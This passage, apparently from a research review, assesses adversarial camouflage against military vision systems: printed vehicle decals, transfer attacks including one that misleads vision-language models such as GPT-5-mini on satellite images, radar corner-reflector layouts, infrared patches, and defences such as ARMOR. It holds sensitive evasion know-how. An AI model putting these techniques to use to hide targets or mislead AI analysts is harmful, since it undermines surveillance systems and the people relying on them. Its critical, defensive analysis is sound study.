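These detectors may have resisted, when Du and colleagues' detector did not, partly because Shrestha and colleagues' decal had to work on every vehicle from every height. Du and colleagues designed each sheet for one street or one car park. In a side experiment on SegFormer-B0 with 24 overhead views, a printable decal designed for all vehicles succeeded 10 times, while printable decals designed separately for each picture succeeded all 24 times. The separate decals show an upper limit rather than a practical attack, because the team scored each one on the same picture it was designed for. Still, it is easier for an army to hide one parked vehicle from a camera on a predictable path than to design one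 sheet for its whole fleet.

### The printed test

Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the decal from the same position. A model photographed from close by fills as many pixels as a real vehicle photographed from proportionally farther away, so the pictures correspond to heights between about 12 and 49 metres. Lian and colleagues' test with model aircraft relied on the same geometry. This method reproduces size and angle, but not haze, vibration or the way full-size bodywork shines.

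In 21 of the pairs, the equivalent height fell within the range of the simulation. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 pictures without the decal and in all 21 with it. Zero successes do not prove that the true rate is zero. With *n* independent trials and no successes, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 21 failures in 21 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.133. The team's simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was 0.121, so the test could not rule it out. At that rate, all 21 trials would still fail about one time in fifteen.

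The test is weaker than the bound of 0.133 makes it look, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions and pictures from the same position are not independent. Counting seven trials instead of 21 raises the bound to 0.35. The comparison rate of 0.121 is also puzzling, since the four detectors' simulated rates never exceeded 0.11 at any viewing angle. RetinaNet's rate over the whole simulation was 0.051, and at that rate 21 straight failures would happen one time in three. Most of that 0.051 came from the plain decal, though.

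The decal worked once, lowering RetinaNet's score for the vehicle from 0.570 to 0.356 in a picture that the team excluded because its equivalent height was below the simulated range. That fits the simulations, where the decal had a stronger effect close up, but it is a single picture. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a proper test would need about 100 pairs at a fixed distance and angle. They warn readers not to cite their bound as a finding about full-size vehicles outdoors.

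They also take some comfort from two earlier studies, one by RAND and one by Woo and Lee, which they count as independent evidence of a gap between edited images and real ones.

### An old experiment in a new table

All eleven of Woo and Lee's physical scores match those of Du and colleagues to three decimal places, not only the scores for roof patches on the street, and the table's caption cites the earlier paper. Woo and Lee's frame counts, 2,126 for the car park and 5,225 for the street, also equal the sums of the frames that Du and colleagues filmed with and without patches. The text reads as though Woo and Lee had filmed the cars themselves, which may be why Shrestha and colleagues counted the paper as a separate study. Only RAND's trial remains as independent support for their null result.

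The results from edited images do appear to be new. Woo and Lee trained their own YOLOv3 car detector and designed new patches for the street scene. The roof patch lowered the detector's scores by 73 per cent and the strips around the car lowered them by 86 per cent, close to the 71 and 81 per cent in the original study. They also report average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Placement | No patch | Random patch | Designed patch |
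|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 56.2 | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Strips on three sides of the car | 56.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Strips on two sides of the car | 56.2 | 39.7 | 10.9 |

Woo and Lee's conclusion that the optimised patterns caused most of the damage holds, by average precision, only for the strips on two sides. A random sheet on the roof lowered average precision by 36 points, compared with 50 for the designed sheet, and random strips on three sides lowered it by 29, compared with 49. The random roof sheet looks weaker by detection score, which it lowered by only 29 per cent. But a modest drop in score can rank many cars below their neighbours and the false alarms, and average precision then falls steeply.

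Woo and Lee's conclusion that simulated weather is unnecessary has the same problem. They reached it because adding rain, fog and snow during design made the patches worse at lowering scores. But the patches designed with weather reduced average precision more than those designed without it, in all three placements and on both clear and weathered test images.

The clearest lesson about altitude comes from Woo and Lee's test of smoothing. Strips designed without any penalty for speckle lowered scores by only 33 per cent on clear images. A moderate penalty raised this to about 80 per cent, while a very heavy one produced a nearly uniform strip and a reduction of 47 per cent. The test used no printer or camera, but the software shrank each picture to 256 pixels square before the detector processed it, which probably blended away the finest texture as a distant camera would.

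### One pattern for many vehicles

Researchers at TNO, the Dutch research organisation behind the aircraft patches of 2020, had earlier asked whether a single pattern could work on vehicles of different kinds, sizes and orientations. In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf tested this in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, using a public set of military videos. Nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a civilian SUV, drove in circles 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the cameras, which recorded visible light by day and infrared by day and night.

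The researchers added a faint pattern to the entire video frame instead of printing one. It changed each pixel by at most 3 per cent of its range, so that an untrained viewer would be unlikely to notice. They then measured how far the pattern reduced the average precision of a YOLOv3 detector whose workings they knew completely.

On daytime infrared video, a pattern designed only on vehicles at 1,500 metres cut average precision at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, and scrambling the pattern's pixels removed most of its effect. A pattern designed on two vehicles cut average precision for the other seven from 0.62 to 0.02. The same approach was weaker in visible light, where average precision fell from 0.70 to 0.19. The vehicles were circling, so each test also covered every orientation.

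This is good evidence that a detector can have a weakness that does not depend on the vehicle's type or direction, but it is much weaker evidence about printed patterns at a distance. Van Lier and colleagues added the overlay after the camera had recorded the scene, so it stayed equally sharp whether the tank was one kilometre away or four. A printed sheet on the tank's roof would have shrunk in the image along with the tank. The cameras also viewed the vehicles from the side, and an attacker would need access to the video stream to add the overlay.

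The patterns were much less effective on kinds of recording they were not designed for. The pattern designed on daytime infrared reduced average precision by 39 per cent on night-time infrared and by 29 per cent in visible light. The pattern designed in visible light reduced it by 7 per cent on daytime infrared and by 2 per cent on night-time infrared.

### Counting pixels instead of metres

The number of pixels across the patch explains most of the apparent conflict between the results at 60 metres and at 30. Du and colleagues filmed the car park with a 24-millimetre lens and a 23.5-millimetre-wide sensor, which together cover a strip of ground about 59 metres wide from 60 metres up. RAND does not give its drone camera's field of view, but a common wide-angle drone camera, like the one Shrestha and colleagues simulated, covers about 55 metres from 100 feet (30 metres). The patches were nearly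 the same size, and if RAND used a similar camera, the two cameras covered nearly the same width of ground.

| Test | Width of patch | Height | Approximate pixels across the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, car park | 1.19 m | 60 m | 39 in 1080p video, 78 in 4K |
| RAND, highest point with any effect | 1.22 m | 30 m | 43 |
| RAND, most of the footage | 1.22 m | 122 m | 11 |
| Shrestha and colleagues, simulated | 2 m | 19–30 m | 47 to 75 |
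| Shrestha and colleagues, simulated | 2 m | 50–63 m | 23 to 28 |
| Satellite at 0.30 m per pixel | 2 m | orbit | 7 |

The figures for Du and colleagues and for RAND are estimates, because Du and colleagues do not state the size of their video frames, and a narrower lens on RAND's drone would have put more pixels on its sheets. The RAND rows assume 1080p, the resolution RAND used for nearly all its footage. By these estimates, the printed sheets had an effect at roughly 40 pixels and above, and RAND's had none at 11. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, which used a different kind of model, most of the drop in effect also occurred between about 75 and 35 pixels.

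Pixel count does not fully explain how well a printed pattern works. At around 40 pixels, RAND's sheets only made the detector split the Jeep into two objects, while Du and colleagues' sheets cut average scores in the car park by 25 to 79 per cent. The most likely reason is the scale at which each team designed its patterns. Du and colleagues used photographs of the site itself, with each trial patch at about its real size, so the design process accounted for detail the camera would blur. RAND's team used existing collections of satellite, aircraft and drone images, and printed its satellite pattern at about a fortieth of the scale it was designed for. Du and colleagues also penalised speckle in their patterns, while RAND's team describes no such penalty.

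The detector may also receive fewer pixels than the camera records. Woo and Lee shrank whole pictures to 256 pixels square. If Du and colleagues had done the same to full frames of the car park, their roof patch would have been about 5 pixels wide in the detector's input, narrower than a two-metre decal in a satellite image. In that case a pattern could work with very few pixels, and something other than pixel count would be the main obstacle at satellite resolution. Their paper does not give enough detail to tell whether they shrank the frames this way. Researchers could remove the doubt in future tests by reporting the width of the patch in the picture that the model processes.

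Zhang and colleagues suggest that defenders run models on several enlarged and reduced copies of each image. A pattern that works at one size may fail at another, so if a model's results differ between copies, an analyst would have a reason to check the image.

### A test that would settle the question for satellites

None of these teams photographed a printed pattern from orbit. Du and colleagues extrapolated their warning about satellites from 60 metres, and Zhang and colleagues extrapolated their scepticism about high-altitude surveillance from 122. A fairly simple experiment would decide between them. Researchers would park real vehicles on open ground and randomly assign each one a designed pattern, a plain grey sheet of the same size, a random pattern in the same colours, or nothing. A commercial satellite would photograph the vehicles at about 0.30 metres per pixel on several days,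 and the researchers would move the sheets to different vehicles between passes.

An aircraft would photograph the same vehicles at about the same time at 5 centimetres per pixel. The researchers could average those pictures down to 30 centimetres per pixel and run the same detectors on them. If the pattern worked in the original aerial pictures but failed in the averaged ones, lost detail would be the cause. If it worked in the averaged pictures but failed in the satellite's, the cause would be something else, such as haze or the satellite's optics or viewing angle. The aerial half is much cheaper, and if the pattern clearly failed there, the satellite half would be hard to justify.

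The detectors should include one that the designers knew and several that they had never used, with thresholds fixed before the first picture is taken. The number of vehicles needed depends on the size of the effect. If the designed pattern hid half the vehicles and the grey sheet hid a tenth, about 20 vehicles in each group would probably be enough to show the difference. If the rates were 15 and 5 per cent, each group would need about 140. Photographing the same 20 vehicles seven times would not be an adequate substitute, because repeat photographs of a vehicle are not independent trials, just as the 21 photographs from seven positions were not.

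Vehicle-sized sheets are also the hardest case for an attacker. A full-size version of Lian and colleagues' painted apron, 40 metres or more across, would span at least 130 pixels in the same satellite image, well above the range in which the smaller patterns failed. A negative result for trucks would therefore not carry over to parked aircraft, and an air force that relies on satellite images would want to test both.

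## What must an attacker know, and which defences hold?

A pattern large enough for a satellite to resolve would still have to fool a detector that the attackers had never seen. They can design it against a substitute, either a public detector or one they train on images like those the enemy's model probably learned from. Using several substitutes usually helps, because a pattern that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

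### RAND's five levels of knowledge

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attack weakens when the attacker lacks a given piece of information. They trained a small classifier to label ten kinds of everyday object with 73 per cent accuracy, then attacked it five times with different amounts of knowledge. They assumed that an attacker who lacked a piece of information would guess it wrong.

| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy (points) | Accuracy left |
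|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65 | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 63 | 10% |
| The training data only | 57 | 16% |
| The design only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Random guessing among ten kinds of object would be right 10 per cent of the time, so even the least informed attacker reduced the model's accuracy to little better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to protect the model's parameters and training data first. Their figures barely support that priority. Hiding the design lowered the attacker's score by 6 points when the attacker had the data and by 3 when it did not. Hiding the data lowered the score by 5 points when the attacker had the design and by 2 when it did not. Differences this small could come from chance in training.

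The experiment is also weak evidence about overhead detectors. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 images, each 32 pixels square and showing one object, such as a dog or a ship. The attackers could change every pixel in the image file, and the model only had to name the object, not locate it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the collection is so uniform that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the target. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the attack weakened by only 2 points, but an army's secret drone footage would differ from its enemy's in far more than sharpness. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon run similar tests on the models it uses.

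### Transfer on overhead images

Results on overhead images vary much more. One sheet designed by Lian and colleagues blinded seven detectors it was not made for, while another had almost no effect on newer models.

The highest recent transfer rates come from attacks that alter the image file. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that name the type of scene in an overhead picture, such as a harbour or a golf course. Their method, FogFool, blends a random fog texture into the picture and adjusts the fog from place to place until three substitute classifiers get the label wrong. They tested the fog on five other classifiers. In a collection with 21 types of scene, it changed an average of 51.6 per cent of the labels that the five had got right. In a larger collection with 44 types, it changed an average of 83.7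 per cent, and at least 74 per cent for every classifier.

Untuned fog of the same density left most classifiers with over 90 per cent of their normal accuracy, so most of the effect came from the tuning. But all eight classifiers were trained on the same pictures, so FogFool's attacker is in the same position as RAND's attacker with the training data. FogFool's attacker must also be able to alter the image file, because nobody can arrange real fog over a harbour to match a computed pattern. The team calls the fog physically plausible because it looks natural.

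Attackers may find a good substitute more easily for vision-language models, which describe a picture or answer questions about it. Such a model typically joins a language model to a ready-made image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers and often comes from a public family called CLIP. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) used five CLIP encoders as substitutes. They paired each satellite image with one of a different kind of place and changed the first image's pixels, by at most 6 per cent of their range, until the encoders represented the two similarly. They then tested the altered image on models they had not used to design it. They counted an attack as successful if a language model judged the description of the altered image to be close to that of the other place.

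Against GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, the attack succeeded in 50.0 per cent of cases with one set of target images and 70.6 per cent with another. Against GeoChat and TeoChat, two models built for satellite images, it succeeded in 70.8 to 75.0 per cent. In one example, the models described a residential area as a car park. An older attack that the team ran for comparison worked better with several substitutes, succeeding against one open model in 6 to 22 per cent of cases with a single encoder and in 42 per cent with all five.

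Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, attacked an earlier step. Some systems look up written reference material that matches a satellite image before they answer a question about it. Han and colleagues added computed clouds and haze to 700 images to make the system retrieve text about weather instead. With the most vulnerable retrieval model, the share of images with weather text among the top five results rose from 0.71 to 43.29 per cent, or 303 images. With the least vulnerable, it rose only to 8.57 per cent. The most affected of six answering models then added false weather to its answers for 172 of those 303 images, about a quarter of the original 700. The attacker needed a copy of the retrieval model's encoders, so these figures do not show that the attack would work on an unknown system.

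All three attacks alter the image file, which an outsider cannot reach in a system like Maven. Zhang and colleagues add that an intruder who could edit the images could also do more damage to the network in other ways. A spy who wanted to stay unnoticed might still prefer to edit the images. Officials have described Maven's language models as receiving the detector's output, and these attacks would affect those models only if they also received the images.

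### Seven defences and their costs

Few researchers have tested defences on overhead images against an attacker who knows the defence. Wang, Lau and colleagues did so in *ARMOR* (2026), using footage of the side street from Du and colleagues' study. They retrained a public YOLOv3 car detector on 780 pictures of the street and tested it on 63 others, with a designed patch on each car's roof. The table gives the detector's average confidence that each car was a car.

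| Defence | No patch | Patch designed against the public detector | Patch designed against the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (public detector) | 0.83 | 0.14 | – |
| Retraining on the street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Retraining, then averaging over noisy copies | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Retraining, then JPEG compression | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Retraining, then masking suspected patches | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
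| ARMOR, a special form of retraining | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The attacker in the last column knew the retrained detector but had not adapted the patch to the noise, compression or masking, so the figures for those three defences could be even lower against an attacker who had.

An army that retrains a public detector on secret images gets some protection. A patch designed against the public version left the retrained one with a confidence of 0.36 instead of 0.14, but that is still below the usual threshold of 0.5. The retrained detector's average precision under this attack was 0.99, so nearly all the patched cars still scored higher than everything else in the pictures. An operator who lowered the threshold would have found almost all of them with few false alarms. That may not hold outside the test setting, a single street filmed by a fixed camera, where the detector had seen the background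 hundreds of times.

Zhang and colleagues suggest splitting the training data into parts, training a model on each, and switching to a spare if an enemy steals the one in use. The switch turns a white-box attack into a weaker black-box one, but each model learns from less data. In their test, three models each trained on a third of the data kept only 10 to 12 per cent accuracy under a black-box attack, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all of it. Accuracy would have been 8 per cent with the stolen model still in use. Splitting the data therefore raises accuracy under attack by 2 to 4 percentage points after a theft, but lowers it by 6 to 8 points if no theft occurs.

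Switching to a different detector design may work better. Wang, Lau and colleagues tested the patch made for the public YOLOv3 on a retrained YOLOv11 nano, a much smaller and newer detector. The patch lowered its confidence from 0.66 to 0.55, a far smaller drop than for the retrained YOLOv3. However, the YOLOv11 nano was less confident than the YOLOv3 when there was no patch.

**Altered inputs.** A defender can scramble each image in a secret way before it reaches the model, and train the model on scrambled images. Zhang and colleagues found that this made attacks much less effective however much the attacker knew. But shuffling the pixels cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent, because such models rely on the shapes that neighbouring pixels form.

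JPEG compression takes less computation and discards fine detail. It cut FogFool's success rate against one classifier from 96.6 to 30.1 per cent, though the attacker had not planned for compression. It did little against the roof patch, which was designed to be smooth enough to still work when printed and seen from a distance. Han and colleagues' clouds, which are also smooth, worked almost as well after compression, blurring and resizing.

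Zhang and colleagues proposed running models on enlarged and reduced copies of each image, but did not test this defence. The reduced copies are more promising, because a truck stays recognisable well after shrinking has blurred a pattern on its roof. On Fang and colleagues' fairly coarse aerial photographs, patches had little effect on a standard detector, but recolouring the whole car defeated it, so the defence should work much better against patches than against full camouflage. It multiplies the computing needed for every image, and at coarse resolution the software may no longer distinguish one type of tank from another.

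Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data so that the model learns the right answers for them. It usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested it on models that recognise the place shown in a photograph. When the loss of ordinary accuracy was limited to 10 points, two models given plain adversarial training recognised the right place in at most 22 and 29 per cent of attacked photographs. A modified method reached 47 and 55 per cent with a loss of under 5 points.

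Detectors need far more labelled data for this than an army is likely to have from a new area. Wang, Lau and colleagues tried adversarial training on the street footage and found it highly unstable, with bad results in every setting. Their alternative, ARMOR, uses random patches, which need no optimisation, and has three stages:

1. They retrain the detector on the local pictures with simulated weather.
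2. They black out everything outside the labelled boxes and put a patch of random pixels on every car, which pushes the detector to rely on the car instead of its surroundings.
3. They mix the original pictures back in, because after the second stage the detector reports many cars that do not exist.

ARMOR's average confidence was 0.62 against a patch designed specifically to defeat it. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars would fall below 0.5. The team also tried other ways of designing the patch, and the strongest version lowered the average to 0.48. ARMOR did much better than the other defences, but an attacker with a copy of the model would still hide many cars.

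ARMOR also did better against printed patches. With the patches on real car roofs, average confidence was 0.01 for the public detector, 0.38 for the ordinarily retrained detector and 0.75 for ARMOR. These patches were designed against the public detector, and nobody has yet printed one designed against ARMOR. ARMOR did worse in motion blur, where its confidence for cars without patches was 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary retraining. That matters for a camera on a moving drone, although ARMOR did well on a separate set of drone pictures of a car park, scoring 0.90 without patches and 0.71 with patches designed against it.

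Van Etten's patch detector found published patches almost perfectly after training on them. PAD, a leading method that looks for patches without learning particular designs, did much worse on the side street. In one example it found only one of two patches. Wang, Lau and colleagues suspect that construction sites and other cluttered areas make a smooth patch look normal.

The largest comparison of defences, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), uses ground-level pictures of pedestrians. It tested eleven defences against 94 kinds of patch on eleven detectors. Without a defence, average precision for people was 31 per cent. The best three methods, including PAD, raised it to about 76 per cent. PAD also held up comparatively well against attackers who designed patches to evade it, while a faster method, SAC, was easy to bypass. But PAD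 took about 30 seconds per image, so one second of video at 30 frames per second would take 15 minutes to process. In photographs of printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches.

Natural-looking patches got past most of the defences but were poor at hiding people. The undefended detectors had an average precision of 71 and 73 per cent against two such designs, compared with 34 to 44 per cent against three garish ones. An attacker may have to accept a less effective patch to avoid notice.

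**Certified defences** come with a mathematical guarantee. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) work on one type in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. It covers one part of a picture at a time with a mask and runs the model on every masked copy. The masks overlap enough that one of them must hide the patch completely, wherever it is. If the model labels every masked copy of the clean picture correctly, it will still correctly label the copy whose mask hides the patch. So if the patch makes the model mislabel the full picture, the labels will disagree and the system will raise an alarm.

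Earlier methods of this type could not give the guarantee for pictures that the model mislabels to begin with, or whose masked copies get different labels. Zhou and colleagues extend the guarantee to some of those pictures. But their method labels whole pictures, and a targeting system has to find objects within them.

Certified defences for detectors require the defender to assume a maximum size and number of patches. In Zheng and colleagues' test with one patch, two certified defences reached an average precision of about 70 per cent, while the best methods without guarantees reached about 87. One of the two needs exponentially more computing as the number of patches grows, which would rule it out for a convoy of ten patched trucks. Masking doesn't help against camouflage that covers the whole truck, because it hides the truck too. The noisy copies in the table are another certified technique,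 designed for faint changes across a whole image. This technique needs thousands of runs per frame and was the weakest of the defences against the transferred roof patch.

### How long an attack stays secret

Zhang and colleagues' main reassurance is that an attack works only until the defender discovers it, because engineers can then use the example to train the model to handle it. RAND estimates that they need days or weeks to develop the fix and hours to send out the software. Schuyler Moore's example of a six-month update cycle suggests that the military may be slower, but an organisation can solve that problem.

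Discovery is much harder to speed up. RAND's diagram gives no figure for it and describes it only as "highly variable" and dependent on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the defender is at a disadvantage when the attack hides something, because nothing appears on the screen.

By a rough calculation, random spot checks could take months to find a hidden truck when only a few appear each day. If one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of Maxar's images, rechecking a random thousandth of them would take about 31 analysts every day. If ten hidden trucks appeared in each day's images, those analysts would find the first after about 100 days on average, even if they never overlooked a truck in the sample. With a thousand hidden trucks a day, they would find at least one on about two days in three.

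RAND's argument therefore applies well to an army that prints one pattern for its whole fleet, but poorly to one that saves the pattern for a few missile launchers, which are also the targets a defender would least want to miss.

A fix may also protect against patterns the defender has not seen. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch detectors on their large collection and tested them on two kinds of patch they had left out. Average precision for people rose by between 4 and 67 points, depending on the detector and the patch. An attacker whose pattern stops working must design a new one, and may not learn that the old one has failed until the enemy strikes a truck carrying it. Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would repaint a pattern the size of a football field every few days, though a roof sheet costs far less to replace.

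Defenders could find hidden vehicles sooner by spot-checking places where the detector's score fell just below its threshold, as it did for the patched cars on the side street, or where a different kind of sensor picked up a vehicle.

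## Do radar, infrared and combined sensors close the gap?

Radar and heat sensors do not record a printed sheet's colours, so they may find a truck that the sheet hides from a camera. Zhang and colleagues at RAND rely on this difference when they write that combining evidence from several kinds of sensor, known as sensor fusion, can further reduce the risk from adversarial attacks. Sensor fusion works only if the other sensors are hard to deceive and the software can handle conflicting readings.

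### How radar makes a picture

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from microwave echoes. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it flies and records each echo from a slightly different place. A computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them all, which gives the image finer detail. Radar provides its own illumination and its pulses pass through cloud and smoke, so it works at night and in bad weather. MSTAR, the best-known public collection of military SAR images, was recorded from 4.5 to 5 kilometres away, with pixels about 30 centimetres wide. By June 2025 two companies, ICEYE and Capella Space, were operating 55 SAR satellites between them.

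A radar image shows how strongly each spot reflects the pulse. A smooth, flat surface bounces the pulse away and looks dark, while the right angles of a vehicle return it and look bright. Only the side facing the radar shows up well, so the same tank looks different from each direction. Grainy noise called speckle also covers the image. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a layperson could tell MSTAR's ten kinds of vehicle apart, which makes it tempting to leave identification to software. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that this difficulty also helps an attacker, who has less need to make a deception look natural.

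Ordinary paint has little effect on a SAR image, which is made from radar echoes. Paint changes how a surface reflects visible light, whose wavelength is under a thousandth of a millimetre. The MSTAR radar used waves about 3 centimetres long, which a film of ink barely affects. Radar-absorbing paint exists, but RAND considers it too costly for most ground vehicles.

### Reflectors on a simulated tank

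The cheapest way to do that is a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles like the inside corner of a box. The plates bounce an incoming pulse back towards the radar. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector 30 centimetres wide can return as much energy as an object with a radar cross section of 500 square metres, enough to obscure whatever stands beside it.

Researchers tested on a computer whether radar reflectors could disrupt vehicle recognition in SAR images. They set images of vehicles into larger landscapes and trained the RetinaNet detector to find each vehicle and name its type. The detector's mean average precision was 57 per cent. It fell to 32 per cent when they added the simulated glare of a reflector to the centre of each vehicle, but reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After they retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it returned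 to 56 per cent.

The detector's recovery after retraining is only partly reassuring, because it was tested on the same trick it was trained on, a small reflector in the middle of the vehicle. RAND did not test larger reflectors, and expects that a big enough one could hide everything near it. RAND also calculated the glare for a radar with a shorter wavelength than the one that took the images, so the size of the drop in the detector's performance is approximate. RAND's stronger argument is that simple software can find a bright spot in a SAR image, and the spot may prompt an analyst to send a camera.

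Lemeire and colleagues, whose work the US Air Force's research office funded, dealt with a practical problem that earlier simulations had avoided. An army on the ground does not know from which direction a radar will look, and a reflector works only when it faces the radar. Their program searches for positions and directions for several reflectors that together cover every side. It looks for the layout *Θ* that makes this average as large as possible:

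(1/*N*) × Σ *L*( *f*( *Iₙ* + *Rₙ*(*Θ*) ), *l* )

*Iₙ* is a real SAR image of the vehicle from direction *n*, and *Rₙ*(*Θ*) is the simulated echo of the reflectors from that direction. *f* is the classifier, AConvNet, *l* is the vehicle's true type, and *L* measures how wrong the classifier is. AConvNet had labelled 99.6 per cent of its test images correctly. The table shows how many correct labels the reflectors changed.

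| Reflectors | What the attacker knew about the viewing angle | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Four, at random positions | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three, designed | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four, designed | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight, designed | Nothing | 82.2% |
| One, designed | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, designed | Exactly | 99.2% |

The last figure comes from testing each reflector on the image it was designed for. Only this row matches the assumptions of earlier simulations, so the very high success rates in those simulations deserve little weight.

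Lemeire and colleagues take the gap between 7.4 and 69.1 per cent as proof that the design matters and that bright spots alone would not fool the model, but their control does not fully support this. The random reflectors could land anywhere in the scene, while the designed ones in their published example are on or close to the vehicle. RAND placed reflectors on the vehicle without any optimisation, and its detector's score still fell by 25 points. A better control would be four reflectors placed at random on the vehicle, just as a printed patch should be compared with a plain board of equal size.

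Changing a vehicle's label is also a modest success. Eight of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR are combat vehicles, so an attack counts as successful if the model calls a T-72 tank a T-62, although the operator would still see a tank. AConvNet only classifies vehicles that are already centred in the image, so the test does not show whether a detector would miss them.

The MSTAR images are another weakness. According to Lemeire and colleagues, all the images of a given vehicle type show one physical scene from different angles. A classifier could therefore score highly by learning the ground around each vehicle. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, found signs of this in *SRAW-Attack*, where a classifier gave more attention to the background than to the target. Their attack exploits this by bending the image slightly, more in the background than at the vehicle.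 It changed an average of 78.6 per cent of correct labels across eight classifiers. Neither team tested how a detector trained on varied ground would respond.

No one has publicly tested these attacks on a real radar in flight, and Lemeire and colleagues still write in the October 2026 revision of their paper that no one has physically demonstrated an attack on SAR target recognition. Their simulation ignores pulses that bounce between the hull and the reflectors, and it does not account for the turret hiding some reflectors from the radar. Outdoors, a crew would need to know the radar's specifications and place each reflector precisely, perhaps where it blocks a hatch or a sight. The layout would stop working if the vehicle shifted against its background.

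### Jamming the radar

Some jammers can change a radar image without any metal plates by recording the radar's pulse and sending back an altered copy, which can place false objects in the scene or hide real ones. The jammer must track the radar accurately, and a good one would fool a human analyst too. Zhang and colleagues at RAND therefore see no reason for an army to limit itself to a signal that fools only software, and they conclude that automatic recognition gives a SAR system no new weakness that an enemy would exploit in practice.

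Later research has tried to design subtler jamming. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026), also from Fudan, proposes a patch that slightly dims a ship in a SAR image. Designed with full knowledge of a YOLOv5 detector, the patch cut the detector's average precision on 100 images from 97.9 to 37.2 per cent. The share of ships missed rose from 4 to 41 per cent, and false detections rose from one in every 23 images to about one per image. The detector still found more than half the ships, so false alarms and low confidence scores caused much of the fall in average precision.

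The best rival patch cut precision only to 64.0 per cent, but the comparison was uneven. The Fudan team used the ground-truth labels to place its own patch on each ship but put the rival patches at random positions. The team also did not test plain dimming of the same strength.

The dimming was done by subtracting brightness from the image file, and the jammer that would produce it is only a proposal. It would be hard to build because a jammer adds a signal to the echo, and the added signal darkens a spot only if its crests line up with the echo's troughs. With 3-centimetre waves, an error of 1.5 centimetres in the distance the signal travels would brighten the ship instead. The bending in *SRAW-Attack* is even further from use on the battlefield, and its designers say it would be challenging to carry out physically.

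The closest thing to a physical test is *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026), which used two small radar units on a laboratory bench. One unit scanned objects across a square 25 centimetres wide while the other injected a false signal timed to match. The false signal imitated the response of a real object, but synchronising the two units often took many attempts, even though the researchers controlled both. It would probably be harder with an enemy's radar aircraft, which would be moving and kilometres away.

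### Patterns that a heat camera can see

Infrared is easier to deceive than radar, and the evidence includes printed objects filmed from drones. A thermal camera records the heat radiation that surfaces give off, which depends on their temperature and emissivity, a measure of how readily a material radiates. Printed colours affect temperature because dark surfaces absorb more sunlight. *CDUPatch*, an attack by Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), uses this effect. Long works at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, as did the five researchers who wrote the 2022 survey of physical attacks.

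One team printed colour gradients on foam boards and photographed them with visible and infrared cameras at the same time. They used the image pairs to train a small model to predict how warm each colour would look, which let them design one pattern by computer for both cameras. On edited drone images from a public collection, the pattern hid 57.5 to 70.4 per cent of the vehicles that four detectors had found, compared with 2.4 to 11.2 per cent for random patches. On the team's own images, the pattern hid 69 per cent of vehicles from YOLOv5 in visible light and 74 per cent in infrared. A version designed without the infrared model hid only 41 per cent in visible light and 21 per cent in infrared. An ordinary camera patch therefore loses much of its effect in infrared, as RAND would expect.

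Long and colleagues then fixed boards 1.2 metres square to car roofs and filmed them with drones that carried both cameras. They report that the boards worked at distances of up to 90 or 100 metres, but their evidence is mostly sample pictures. In one comparison, captioned as a real-world test, the designed pattern had success rates of 71.5 and 75.6 per cent, while no plain coloured board exceeded 11 per cent. They also report 71.5 per cent for the same detector on edited images, so it is unclear how much of the comparison they measured outdoors.

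The method has a bigger limitation, which follows from the equation the team uses for a surface's temperature *T*:

*T*⁴ = *Tₐ*⁴ + *αG* / (*εσ*)

*Tₐ* is the air temperature, *α* the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, *G* the strength of the sunlight, *ε* the emissivity and *σ* the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. With the team's values for black (0.9) and white (0.2), air at 20 °C, strong sunlight of 800 watts per square metre and an emissivity of 0.95, black reaches 106 °C and white 46 °C. Real boards stay much cooler because the equation leaves out cooling by the air, but black still gets hotter than white. At night *G* is zero and both colours settle at the air temperature, so the pattern disappears from the infrared image when armies most need infrared.

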